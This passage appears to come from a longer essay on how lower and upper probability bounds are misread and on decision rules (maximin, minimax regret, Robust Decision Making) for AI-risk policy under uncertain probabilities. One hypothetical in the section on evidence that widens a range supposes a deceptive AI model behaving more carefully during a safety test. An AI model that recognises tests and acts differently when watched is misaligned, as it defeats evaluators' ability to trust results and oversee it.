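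But his remedy has a drawback. In one study Teigen cites, people translated "not certain" into probabilities ranging from 5% to 70%. A legislator who is told that extinction is "not certain", or that it is a "serious risk", has no number to compare with a break-even level.

### What listeners infer from "more than"

People rarely take "more than 10%" to cover everything up to 100%. They assume speakers are as informative as they can be, so someone who believed the figure was 50% would have given a higher minimum. Teigen gives the example of a scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees". Listeners who reason this way will expect about 1.7.

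How far above the stated number listeners guess depends partly on how round the number is. Carcassi (2022), in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals*, models this inference mathematically, building on earlier experiments. "More than 93 people" suggests fewer than 100, because a speaker who picks such a precise number seems to have counted, while "more than 100" suggests a wider range. Ten percent is also round, so listeners may guess somewhat higher, but they might reasonably think that anyone who believed 35% would have said "more than 30%".

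In ordinary conversation, it is sensible to assume that someone who says "at least 5%" believes the number is close to 5%. This assumption fails with bounding arguments because the speaker chooses the number to suit the decision. If a policy breaks even at a 1% risk, a supporter who believes the risk is 40% may say "at least 5%", since that is enough to justify the policy and more people will accept it.

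Tact can widen the gap between the lower bound people state and their best guess. Doctors sometimes tell a patient that a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers at AI companies similarly choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, the lower bounds they give in public may be well below their best guesses.

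Whether a forecast says "more than" or "less than" also affects which outcome people think about. Sigrid Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen asked people to explain a forecast about whether a glacier would shrink to half its size. Those who read that the chance was "over 30%" mostly gave reasons why the ice would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down. A forecaster who believed the chance was 40% could have given either forecast. Other experiments found that speakers who bound a quantity from opposite sides seem to disagree even when their statements are compatible. Someone who puts the AI risk at "more than 10%" and someone who puts it at "less than 15%" may both believe 12%, but an audience would probably think they disagree.

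Listeners may even care more about a forecast's direction than its level. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described an early study with two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A separate group was told that the price did reach $20, and two thirds of them chose the first forecaster as having been more right. *Boundary effect*, a paper on how people judge forecasts afterwards, suggests that a lower bound can benefit in the same way. If El Niño arrives, some listeners may think "at least a 50% chance" was a better forecast than an exact 60%.

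So someone who hears "more than 10%" may be more alarmed than if they had heard "10%", but still have too low a number in mind. There is also some evidence of the opposite mistake. In experiments on forecasts of how many people would survive or die, many participants took a plain number to mean "at least" that number, and those who were better with numbers did so more often. Some of SFist's readers may therefore have taken the number in its headline as a minimum, even though the headline left out the words that said so.

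### Karnofsky's floor and Bensinger's objection

People working on AI risk were arguing about this long before Hubinger's post. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was a nontrivial likelihood of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave the likelihood as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness".

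Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later objected to this practice of stating only a lower bound. He understood its appeal, since a lower bound is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the proposed action. But he argued that readers never learn what the writer expects, and that they anchor on the lowest number in the range. He thought each such choice might be reasonable, but that together they gave the public a badly skewed picture of what researchers believed.

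Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated anchoring, the effect of an initial number on later estimates, with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched it spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the effect over a set of questions and found that people's estimates moved, on average, about half as far as the anchors did. If that held for AI risk, readers who first saw Karnofsky's 1% might end up four or five percentage points below readers who first saw the 10%.

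The comparison with a rigged wheel is a little unfair, because Karnofsky's floor was informative and the wheel's number is not. Readers who knew nothing about AI were right to give the floor some weight, and would have erred only if they kept their own estimates close to it.

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate had prompted Bensinger's comment, pointed out that quoting high numbers out of caution also misleads people. He wanted to keep the question of what to prepare for separate from the question of what is most likely. Karnofsky moved toward this separation in 2021, when he gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The first number is still a lower bound, but readers could now see roughly when he expected the technology to arrive.

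### "Half of AI researchers"

A survey result can contain two lower bounds, one on the share of respondents and one on the probability they gave. After AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers, many people repeated that half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that humans would fail to control AI and that this would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. In a March 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin left out "at least" when they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it say there is "a 10 percent chance" that it will crash. Their next paragraph correctly reported the survey's figure as "10 percent or greater", but people remember the plane comparison.

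Shorter versions of the finding that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more also drop the "half", leaving the claim that AI researchers think there is a 10% risk. The survey doesn't support that, because its result describes the median and puts only loose limits on the average. The average could be as low as 5%, if half the group said exactly 10% and everyone else said zero. It could also be close to 55%, if half were certain of disaster and the others were just under 10%.

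The share who answered "at least 10%" also depends on which question people were asked. The essay mentioned more than 700 researchers, but only about 160 of them had received the question about losing control. Others received a more general question about extinction from AI, and their median answer was 5%. The "at least 10%" figure is popular partly because a majority, or nearly one, seems conclusive. AI Impacts could just as truthfully have reported that half of the people who answered the general question put the risk at 5% or less.

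### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, Arthur Compton had to weigh the danger that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him years later and published his account in 1959. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

That number is a limit on acceptable risk. Like a break-even probability, p*, it contains no information about p, the probability that the air would ignite. But Buck then wrote that the chance had been calculated to be slightly less, which turned the limit into an estimate.

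The physicists don't seem to have calculated any such probability. The main technical report, written in 1946 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, compares the rates at which burning air would gain and lose energy. They found that it would always lose energy faster, and expressed the result as a safety factor. Compton's memoir, published three years before Buck's article, gives no number for the risk. He wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. When a magazine article revived the three-in-a-million figure in the 1970s, Hans Bethe, who had done some of the original calculations, replied that ignition had never been a matter of probability because it was impossible.

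Compton's figure was still circulating in May 2025, when the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. The Guardian explained the name by reporting that Compton had approved the first bomb test after calculating the odds at slightly less than "one in three million". The report presented Compton's limit as a calculated probability and gave it as one-ninth of the original figure.

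The proposal is reasonable, since companies ought to estimate that probability. But Compton is an odd person to name it after, because he supplied the threshold to compare the estimate with. A company that calculated its Compton constant would still have to say, as he did, what level would make it stop. Some readers similarly mistook Bostrom's 97%, a break-even level, for a risk he considered acceptable.

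### Upper bounds on cancer risk

People misread ceilings too, and the longest-running example comes from American rules on chemicals that may cause cancer. Regulators usually have to estimate the effect of a tiny dose on a person from experiments that gave rats or mice very large doses. At each step they have tended to make a cautious assumption, such as that the chemical's potency is at the upper end of its statistical range, or that a person lives beside the factory for 70 years.

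In its 1986 guidelines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained that the standard method gives a plausible upper limit, and that the true risk "may be as low as zero". That warning is easy to forget in the next calculation. Suppose the upper limit is one cancer per 100,000 people and a million people are exposed. Multiplying gives 10 cancers, so a rule that prevents them for $50 million seems to cost $5 million per case. But 10 is the plausible maximum, and if the true number is one, the rule costs $50 million per case.

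Cautious values also compound. Suppose the risk is the product of five independent inputs, such as the amount of the chemical in the air and the amount a person breathes. Each is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Give all five logarithms the same standard deviation, σ, and set each input at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645σ above the middle of its curve. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the result lies

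5 × 1.645σ = 8.22σ

above the middle. But independent errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 × σ, or 2.24σ. The result is therefore 8.22/2.24 = 3.68 standard deviations above the middle, which is about the 99.99th percentile. Someone who wanted to be 95% sure of not understating the risk has chosen a figure with only about a one in 8,500 chance of being too low.

If each of the five cautious values is three times its median, their product is 3^5, or 243, times the median risk. The 95th percentile of the product is only about 12 times the median, and the average, which a cost-benefit calculation should use, is about three times the median. Using the 243-fold ceiling as the estimate would overstate the expected benefit of a rule about 80-fold.

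In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that such estimates also lead regulators to prioritize the wrong chemicals. Suppose one chemical has a well-understood risk of 5 in 100,000, and another has a median estimate of 1 in 100,000 but is less well studied, so its 95th percentile is 10 in 100,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the second chemical's expected risk is about 2.7 in 100,000. Regulators who rank the two by their upper bounds will address the second first, although the first is expected to cause nearly twice as many cancers among the same number of people.

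Adam Finkel, who defended the EPA's approach, replied that critics exaggerated the bias. Some assumptions in the standard method are not cautious, and the method can miss people who are unusually sensitive to a chemical. The arithmetic above also assumes that the five inputs are independent and equally uncertain. If nearly all of the uncertainty comes from one input, or if they all rise and fall together, the product stays near the 95th percentile. Regulators therefore have to work out case by case how much an estimate overstates the risk, and they can do that only if they know which inputs were set high.

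When a floor for AI risk is calculated by multiplying the lowest defensible value for each step, the caution in each value compounds and pushes the result further down. Anyone who reads the floor as an estimate may therefore underestimate the risk by a large factor.

### Wording that keeps a bound a bound

A speaker can prevent most of these misreadings by giving both ends of the range, a best guess, and the decision the bound is meant to inform. An AI researcher might say (with invented numbers), "My best guess is 25%, and anything from 10% to 60% seems reasonable. This policy is worth adopting at 5%, so even my lowest figure supports it."

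Each part prevents a different mistake. The upper end stops people from assuming that the truth is just above 10%. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Union's food safety regulator, prevents the same kind of mistake with ceilings by stating that "less than 5%" means between 0% and 5%. The best guess is included because people often treat every value in a range as equally likely, which would lead them to the midpoint of 35%. Mentioning the policy explains why anyone brought up the lower numbers.

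Since 1996, Congress has required the EPA to give the expected or central estimate of a risk, along with the appropriate upper and lower bounds, when it publishes a risk estimate in support of a drinking-water rule. An official who wants to multiply the risk by the number of people exposed can then use the expected or central estimate instead of a bound.

The evidence that such wording works is encouraging but incomplete. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2015 that adding a best estimate to a range made people more likely to see the middle values as the most probable. Ranges also seem to do little harm to a speaker's credibility. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that putting a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly. Most of those figures were about present facts, such as unemployment,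 so the result may not apply to a forecast of extinction.

People may also like ranges less when the probability is low. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people found a range more useful than a single number when the probability was high, but preferred the single number when it was low. The reasons were unclear. Nobody seems to have tested the complete wording, with both ends of the range, a best guess and a break-even level, on a claim about AI.

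Teigen recommends stating an estimate in a full sentence that includes its context, and phrasing it in more than one way. That helps readers who see the whole sentence, but a headline has room for only one number, and the researcher in the example can't control which one an editor picks. Leading with the best guess is safest because it is the only one of the three numbers that people can use as an estimate without misunderstanding what the speaker believes. Someone who has a floor but no best guess should say so, for example, "I can defend 10%, and I don't know how much higher it is."

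## Choosing between policies when the probability is a range

Someone who can defend a probability of at least 10%, but has no best guess, can't tell whether to support a policy that breaks even at 15%. The town by the river has the same problem when its engineers' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability. The council can pick one probability anyway, or it can keep the whole range and adopt a rule for choosing between policies based on it.

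### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known reason for keeping a range comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND. In his example, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a marble drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is blue. Many of the same people prefer a bet on blue or yellow to a bet on red or yellow.

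No single probability for blue makes both choices sensible. Preferring red to blue makes sense only if blue has less than a one-third chance. Then "red or yellow", which wins whenever the marble isn't blue, has more than a two-thirds chance, while "blue or yellow" has exactly two thirds. People who choose red in the first case should therefore choose "red or yellow" in the second.

The popular choices all have known odds. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that this preference is deliberate and orderly. People act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst.

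A set of every probability compatible with the evidence can represent what these people believe. Red has a one-third chance, blue has anything from zero to two thirds, and yellow has the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion. The entry also mentions a rival explanation of the choices, that people suspect anyone offering a bet with hidden odds of having rigged it.

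A government could average its advisers' opinions instead of keeping them all, but the answer may depend on when it averages. Suppose an AI system has two safeguards. One adviser thinks each has a one-third chance of failing, another thinks each has a two-thirds chance, and both consider the failures independent. The first adviser therefore puts the chance that both safeguards fail at 1/9, and the second puts it at 4/9, which averages to about 28%. If the government first averages the estimates for each safeguard, it gets one half for each, and multiplying them gives 25%. To accept both one half for each safeguard and 28% for both failing, the government would have to believe that the failures are linked, which both advisers deny.

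### Three policies

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the plausible values of p run from 0.1% to 20%. That is close to the gap between the skeptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration. The government can do nothing, require moderate safeguards that cost 5 units and remove half of the risk, or halt AI development, which costs 60 units and removes 90% of it. The expected losses are

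- doing nothing: 1000p
- safeguards: 5 + 500p
- halt: 60 + 100p.

| Policy | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 13.75% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 50 | 137.5 | 200 |
| Safeguards | 5.5 | 10 | 30 | 73.75 | 105 |
| Halt | 60.1 | 61 | 65 | 73.75 | 80 |

Safeguards break even with doing nothing at a probability of 1%. The halt costs 55 units more than safeguards and removes another 40% of the risk, so it breaks even with them at 55/400, or 13.75%. Both break-even points lie inside the range, so each policy is best in some part of it.

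Governments face a similar choice over greenhouse gases. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, an aggressive policy costs more than a moderate one but allows less warming and prevents more damage.

### What a range can rule out

The most cautious rule rejects a policy only if another beats it at every probability in the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls this maximality. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, keeps a policy only if it is the best at some probability in the set. Neither rule eliminates any policy here.

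The two rules can disagree, though. Suppose the government could also issue voluntary guidelines that cost 3 units and remove a fifth of the risk, for an expected loss of 3 + 800p. The guidelines beat doing nothing when p is above 1.5%, safeguards when p is below about 0.7%, and the halt when p is below about 8%. No single alternative beats them at every value of p, so they remain permissible under maximality. But they are not the best choice at any value of p, so E-admissibility rules them out.

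If the risk is at least 2%, safeguards are better than doing nothing, because they are better at any risk above 1%. This floor doesn't settle whether safeguards are better than a halt. A ceiling of 10% would settle that in favor of safeguards, which are better than a halt at any risk below 13.75%. So once people accept the 2% floor, whether the risk is 3% or 6% doesn't affect the choice, and the evidence they need is about whether it is above or below 13.75%.

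The policies should be compared at the same value of p, because the same p applies to both. With a 2% floor, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20 to 200, and safeguards have one of 15 to 105. Safeguards have the lower expected loss at every value of p in the range, but an official who sees only the two ranges of losses might conclude from their overlap that either policy could turn out better.

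These rules are hard to object to because they require so little, but they may leave the government with two or three policies and no guidance on which to choose.

### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a version for sets of probabilities. A person finds each option's lowest expected payoff across the set, then chooses the option for which it is highest. For losses, this means minimizing the largest expected loss. The largest expected losses are 200 for doing nothing, 105 for safeguards and 80 for the halt, so under this rule the government should halt.

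Every policy's expected loss in this example rises with p, so the worst case is at the top of the range. A government that follows maximin therefore acts as if p were 20%. It would halt even though, if the risk is 0.1%, halting has about eleven times the expected loss of safeguards.

The disagreement about p then becomes a disagreement about the top of the range. If the highest plausible value is 13%, maximin favors safeguards (70 units) over the halt (73). If it is 14%, maximin favors the halt (74) over safeguards (75). One adviser who says 14% can change the decision, however many others say 1%. Consulting more advisers can never lower the highest estimate, so under maximin it tends to produce more drastic policies.

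The worst case also depends on which dangers people include. Suppose enforcing a halt would add a 3% chance of an equally costly war. The expected loss from the halt rises by 30 units, which makes its worst case 110, and maximin now favors safeguards. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't even conceive of all the relevant events for frontier AI. If so, the list of dangers is incomplete for every policy, and the answer may depend on which policy people have examined most closely. (Simulation-based methods, which test policies in many possible futures, can uncover some of the missing cases.)

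### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic rule called minimax regret. A policy's regret at a given p is its expected loss minus that of the best policy at the same p. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret over the range of p is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this largest regret as an action's "maximum distance from optimality".

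| Policy | Regret if p = 0.1% | Regret if p = 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Safeguards | 4.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Halt | 59.1 | 0 | 59.1 |

Under minimax regret, the government should choose safeguards, because they would never do more than 25 units worse than the best policy for the true value of p. Unlike maximin, this rule considers both ends of the range. A halt looks good if the risk is 20%, but at 0.1% it wastes almost 60 units.

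The top of the range still matters, though less. Safeguards remain the choice until the top passes about 28.5%. If the top is 50%, which is Geoffrey Irving's estimate, the largest regret for safeguards is 145 and the government should halt.

More strangely, an option nobody would choose can affect the decision under minimax regret. Suppose the range runs from 0.1% to 28%. The largest regret is 57 for safeguards and 59.1 for the halt, so safeguards win. Now suppose the legislature rules out doing nothing. The halt's regret at 0.1% is then measured against safeguards instead, and its largest regret falls to 54.6, below the 57 for safeguards. The government should now halt, although nothing about either the halt or safeguards has changed.

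If the government is choosing between only two policies, it can reduce its largest regret further by drawing lots. With a floor of 2%, safeguards have a largest regret of 25 and the halt has one of 47. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the best mixture for such cases. Here the government would halt with a probability of 25/(25 + 47), or about 35%, and its largest expected regret would be

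(25 × 47) / (25 + 47) = 16.3.

Few voters would accept a lottery to decide whether to stop AI development. The government could instead halt about a third of AI projects, but that would achieve a third of the benefit only if the researchers didn't move to the remaining projects.

Economists have used minimax regret for climate policy, where they can't agree on the right model. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) combines six climate models with seven discount rates. It works out the best path for cutting emissions under each of the 42 combinations, then measures how much welfare each path would lose under the other 41. The path with the smallest maximum regret uses a relatively low discount rate.

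That result depends on the 42 combinations. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) points out that researchers have studied many other climate models, and that nothing justifies thinking one of these six is correct. Minimax regret therefore has a milder form of maximin's problem, because someone has to decide which possibilities to count.

### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think that a rational person can't have a range of probabilities at all. The Princeton philosopher Adam Elga argues for this with two bets on some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

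- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Suppose you know you will be offered bet A and then, immediately after, bet B. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%. But if your range is 10% to 80%, bet A looks good at some of these probabilities and bad at others, so a permissive rule like E-admissibility lets you refuse it. The same goes for bet B, so you could follow the rule both times and give up a certain $5.

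A legislature could make this mistake by voting on measures one at a time. Suppose one bill gains 15 units if advanced AI proves safe and loses 10 if it doesn't, and another bill does the reverse. Passing both gains 5 units in either case, but legislators who reject each bill because it might cause a loss give up that gain.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers several ways to repair the permissive rules. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then you would be setting exact betting odds on vague evidence, which the range was meant to avoid. You could narrow your range to fit each choice you make, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. Or you could require your choices to make sense as a sequence, so that refusing bet A commits you to accepting bet B. Elga objects that bet B has the same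 payoffs whether or not you were offered bet A first, so if you care only about money, your earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

Someone who follows maximin would refuse either bet alone but accept the two together. They would refuse each alone because bet A has an expected loss of $5 if the probability is 80%, and bet B has one of $7.50 if it is 10%. But once they have taken bet A, adding bet B guarantees a gain of $5. They can foresee this before the first bet, so they take both rather than end up with nothing. Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Jake Chandler replies to Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*.

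Elga conceded in 2012 that maximin escapes his argument. Anna Mahtani, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks he conceded too much. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016), she points out that maximin escapes the argument only if people can predict their own later choices. People with vague beliefs often decide such bets on a whim, and might decide differently five minutes later. Her point seems even stronger for governments, because a legislative majority that passes the first bill expecting to pass the second may lose an election in between.

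Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They think a decision rule can be reasonable even if it permits someone to refuse both bets. This view is harder to accept when the person knows about both bets in advance and cares only about money.

Even if Elga is right, his argument wouldn't settle which probability a government should use. He says that two people with the same evidence may both be rational while holding different exact probabilities. If one minister put the risk at exactly 0.5% and another at exactly 15%, their cabinet would still have to choose between policies using a range. It could, however, follow Elga's practical advice to consider related policies together.

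### Evidence that widens the range

More evidence can make a decision harder by widening the range of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White illustrates this with a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the claim is true covers the coin's markings, then writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. They toss the coin. Before you look, the chance of heads is 50%. You look and see "true". The coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, and you have no idea whether it is, so the chance of heads could now be anything from 0% to 100%. Seeing "false" would have widened the range just as much.

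A person who follows maximin may therefore pay to avoid learning something. Suppose a bet on heads wins $12 and loses $10. Before looking at the coin, the person takes the bet because its expected value is $1. After looking, they refuse it because its worst expected value is a loss of $10. They know this in advance, so they should pay up to $1 not to look. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, mentions this willingness to pay as a drawback of the rule.

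Suppose officials agree that the risk is 10%, which makes safeguards the best of the three policies. A new model then passes a safety test without a single failure. Officials who think the model can't recognize tests lower their estimate to 2%. Others think a deceptive model would be more careful than a safe one, and raise theirs to 15%. With a range of 2% to 15%, the halt loses at most 75 units and safeguards lose at most 80. Under maximin, the government should therefore respond to a perfect test result by halting AI development, but under minimax regret it should keep the safeguards. Their largest regret is 5 units, compared with 47 for the halt.

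Defenders of ranges reply that none of the officials reasoned badly. The officials agreed on 10% but had always disagreed about what a clean test would mean, and the test exposed that disagreement. This explains why the range widened, but not why a government should pay to avoid learning the result. A better response would be to run another test of whether the model can recognize when it is being tested.

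*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) explains that maximin can also lead people to abandon their own plans if they can use one set of probabilities today and an unrelated one tomorrow. Mathematicians have found conditions on the sets that prevent this, but a government whose advisers change every few years is unlikely to meet them.

At the other extreme, a range can be so wide that evidence never narrows it. Suppose officials learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. An estimate of 0.1% should rise to about 1%, and one of 20% to about 71%. But 0% stays at 0% and 100% stays at 100%, so a range that begins as 0% to 100% never shrinks. To learn from evidence, officials have to start with a range whose lower end is above 0% and whose upper end is below 100%, which requires some judgment about how low or high the probability could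 be.

### Can policymakers avoid choosing a probability?

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) rejects the idea that the probability of a catastrophe can be too uncertain to quantify. People who say they can't put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the subway to work, so they must think the chance is very small. A person can decline a bet, but someone at a crosswalk has to cross or wait. Policymakers also have to choose, because doing nothing about a risk amounts to a bet that acting would cost more than it is worth. Phillips-Robins concludes that they should make the best estimates they can and use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, backed by a careful argument in words.

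A policy choice implies only a range for p. If a government chooses safeguards in the three-policy example, an observer can infer that it is acting as if p were between 1% and 13.75%. The observer can't tell whether the government believes p is 2% or 12%, and the government doesn't need to know which is right to make the choice.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, makes a different objection. Someone could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Similarly, if you were offered a draw from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in an unknown proportion, winning $1,000 for blue and losing $1,000 for green, nobody could learn from your choice what is in the urn. Sunstein thinks the same may be true of the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years, and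 he asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

But Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation. Officials can usually say something like "above 1% but below 5%", which he calls bounded uncertainty. Giving such a range is consistent with Phillips-Robins's view that officials should use numbers. The two still disagree, mostly about whether officials should also estimate how likely each value within the range is.

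The obvious way to do that is to treat every value as equally likely, which Sunstein considers arbitrary because officials have no more reason to believe this than anything else about the values. In the three-policy example, the average is about 10% if every percentage from 0.1% to 20% is equally likely. If p is instead as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, which also seems like a neutral assumption, the average is about 4%.

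The difference doesn't matter for this decision, because the expected losses rise in a straight line with p and so depend only on its average. Safeguards are the best choice for any average between 1% and 13.75%. An official who follows Phillips-Robins can therefore use a bounding argument about the average. Advisers who disagree about how to weight the range may still agree that its average falls between those two levels, even though the range extends beyond both.

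### When the worst case should decide

Phillips-Robins also argues against maximin. A regulator who follows the rule would have to reject a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term problem that the trials missed, because the worst case would be terrible if millions of people took it. Supporters of maximin could limit the rule to threats above some level of plausibility, but setting that level requires the probabilities they were trying to avoid. The rule also often gives no guidance, because a disaster such as a pandemic remains possible under every policy.

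These objections are strongest against an older version of maximin, which ignores probabilities and compares the worst outcomes. In the three-policy example, a catastrophe can happen under any policy, and the total loss if it does is 1,000 units after doing nothing, 1,005 after safeguards and 1,060 after a halt. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome should do nothing, because precautions add to the loss when the catastrophe happens anyway. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version avoids this by comparing expected losses. It also supports approving the drug. If the problem would harm five million people and its probability is at most 0.001%, the expected number harmed is at most 50, far fewer than the thousands of lives the drug would probably save. But the objection about thresholds still applies to their version, because someone has to decide where the range ends.

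Sunstein views maximin more favorably, though he doesn't recommend it as a general rule. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense under three conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, imagines a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

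Real policies rarely offer such an easy choice. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. Under maximin, a regulator should ban it to avoid the $10 million loss, which seems foolish. He would ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what people give up to avoid it. He thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst cases are far apart, the possible gains are similar, and the cautious choice doesn't cause very large losses.

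In the three-policy example, safeguards improve the worst case by 95 units compared with doing nothing and could be at most 4.5 units worse, so Sunstein's conditions clearly support them. A halt improves the worst case by only 25 units compared with safeguards and could be 54.6 units worse, so his conditions don't support it. They therefore favor safeguards, as does minimax regret, which also compares what a cautious choice could save with what it could waste.

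The conclusion depends on the numbers. If advanced AI would bring very large benefits, a halt would lose more than 60 units and look even worse. Sunstein's earlier article, *Maximin*, warns that strict regulation can prevent "miracles" as well as disasters. But if the top of the range were 50%, a halt would improve the worst case by 145 units compared with safeguards, and the same conditions would favor it. Tokson's call for maximin in AI policy is therefore more convincing for moderate safety rules than for a ban, unless there is good evidence that the risk could be that high.

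A society also faces more than one possible catastrophe. Sunstein imagines a society with 10, 20 or even 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few potential catastrophes and have nothing left for a very bad event that will almost certainly happen.

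Sunstein doesn't think any simple rule can settle the hardest cases. He considers it reasonable to take strong protective measures, including against AI, when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting for more information would be unwise. He accepts that some of these measures may prove unnecessary. But safeguards and a halt could both count as strong measures, so the government would still have to decide whether the extra protection from a halt is worth another 55 units.

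## Testing policies against many possible futures

Maximin and minimax regret are both rules for choosing from a fixed list of policies. If every policy on the list does badly somewhere in the range, a government may gain more by changing the policies than by arguing over which rule to use. Robust Decision Making can help identify what to change. Analysts test policies across many simulated futures to find where each one fails, and only then ask how likely those futures are.

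### How Robust Decision Making works

The method began at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could inform decisions. In their 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the three suggested that planners ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

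They designed the method for deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the model behind them. An ordinary analysis starts with the probabilities and works out the best policy from them, so anyone who rejects the probabilities can reject the result. Robust Decision Making leaves the probabilities until last:

1. List the policies and decide what would count as failure.
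2. Simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, without treating any future as more likely than another.
3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. Revise the policies to remove those weaknesses, and test them again.
5. Ask how likely the remaining failure conditions are, and choose.

The three AI policies from earlier have expected losses of 1000p for doing nothing, 5 + 500p for safeguards and 60 + 100p for a halt. If officials decide that a policy fails when its expected loss is more than 65 units, the halt fails when p is above 5%, doing nothing fails above 6.5%, and safeguards fail above 12%.

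Analysts can work that out by hand because only p is uncertain. But officials may also not know r, the share of risk that the safeguards remove. Safeguards then fail whenever p × (1 − r) is more than 6%. If they remove 80% of the risk, they fail when p is above 30%, but if they remove only 20%, they fail when p is above 7.5%. Once the costs, the timing and other countries' reactions are uncertain too, the failure conditions become very hard to find by hand. Analysts therefore run many combinations of values and use an algorithm to search for a short description that fits most of the failures.

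In this example, the description of when the policy fails might be "p is above 7.5% and the safeguards remove less than a fifth of the risk". This is a bounding argument with more than one unknown. Officials would still have to judge whether the failure condition is plausible, but that is easier than agreeing on a value for p. They could respond by paying for early tests of whether the safeguards work.

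Lempert (2015) presented the computer as a way to help people discuss a decision, and not as something that should dictate the conclusion.

### How wrong can an estimate be?

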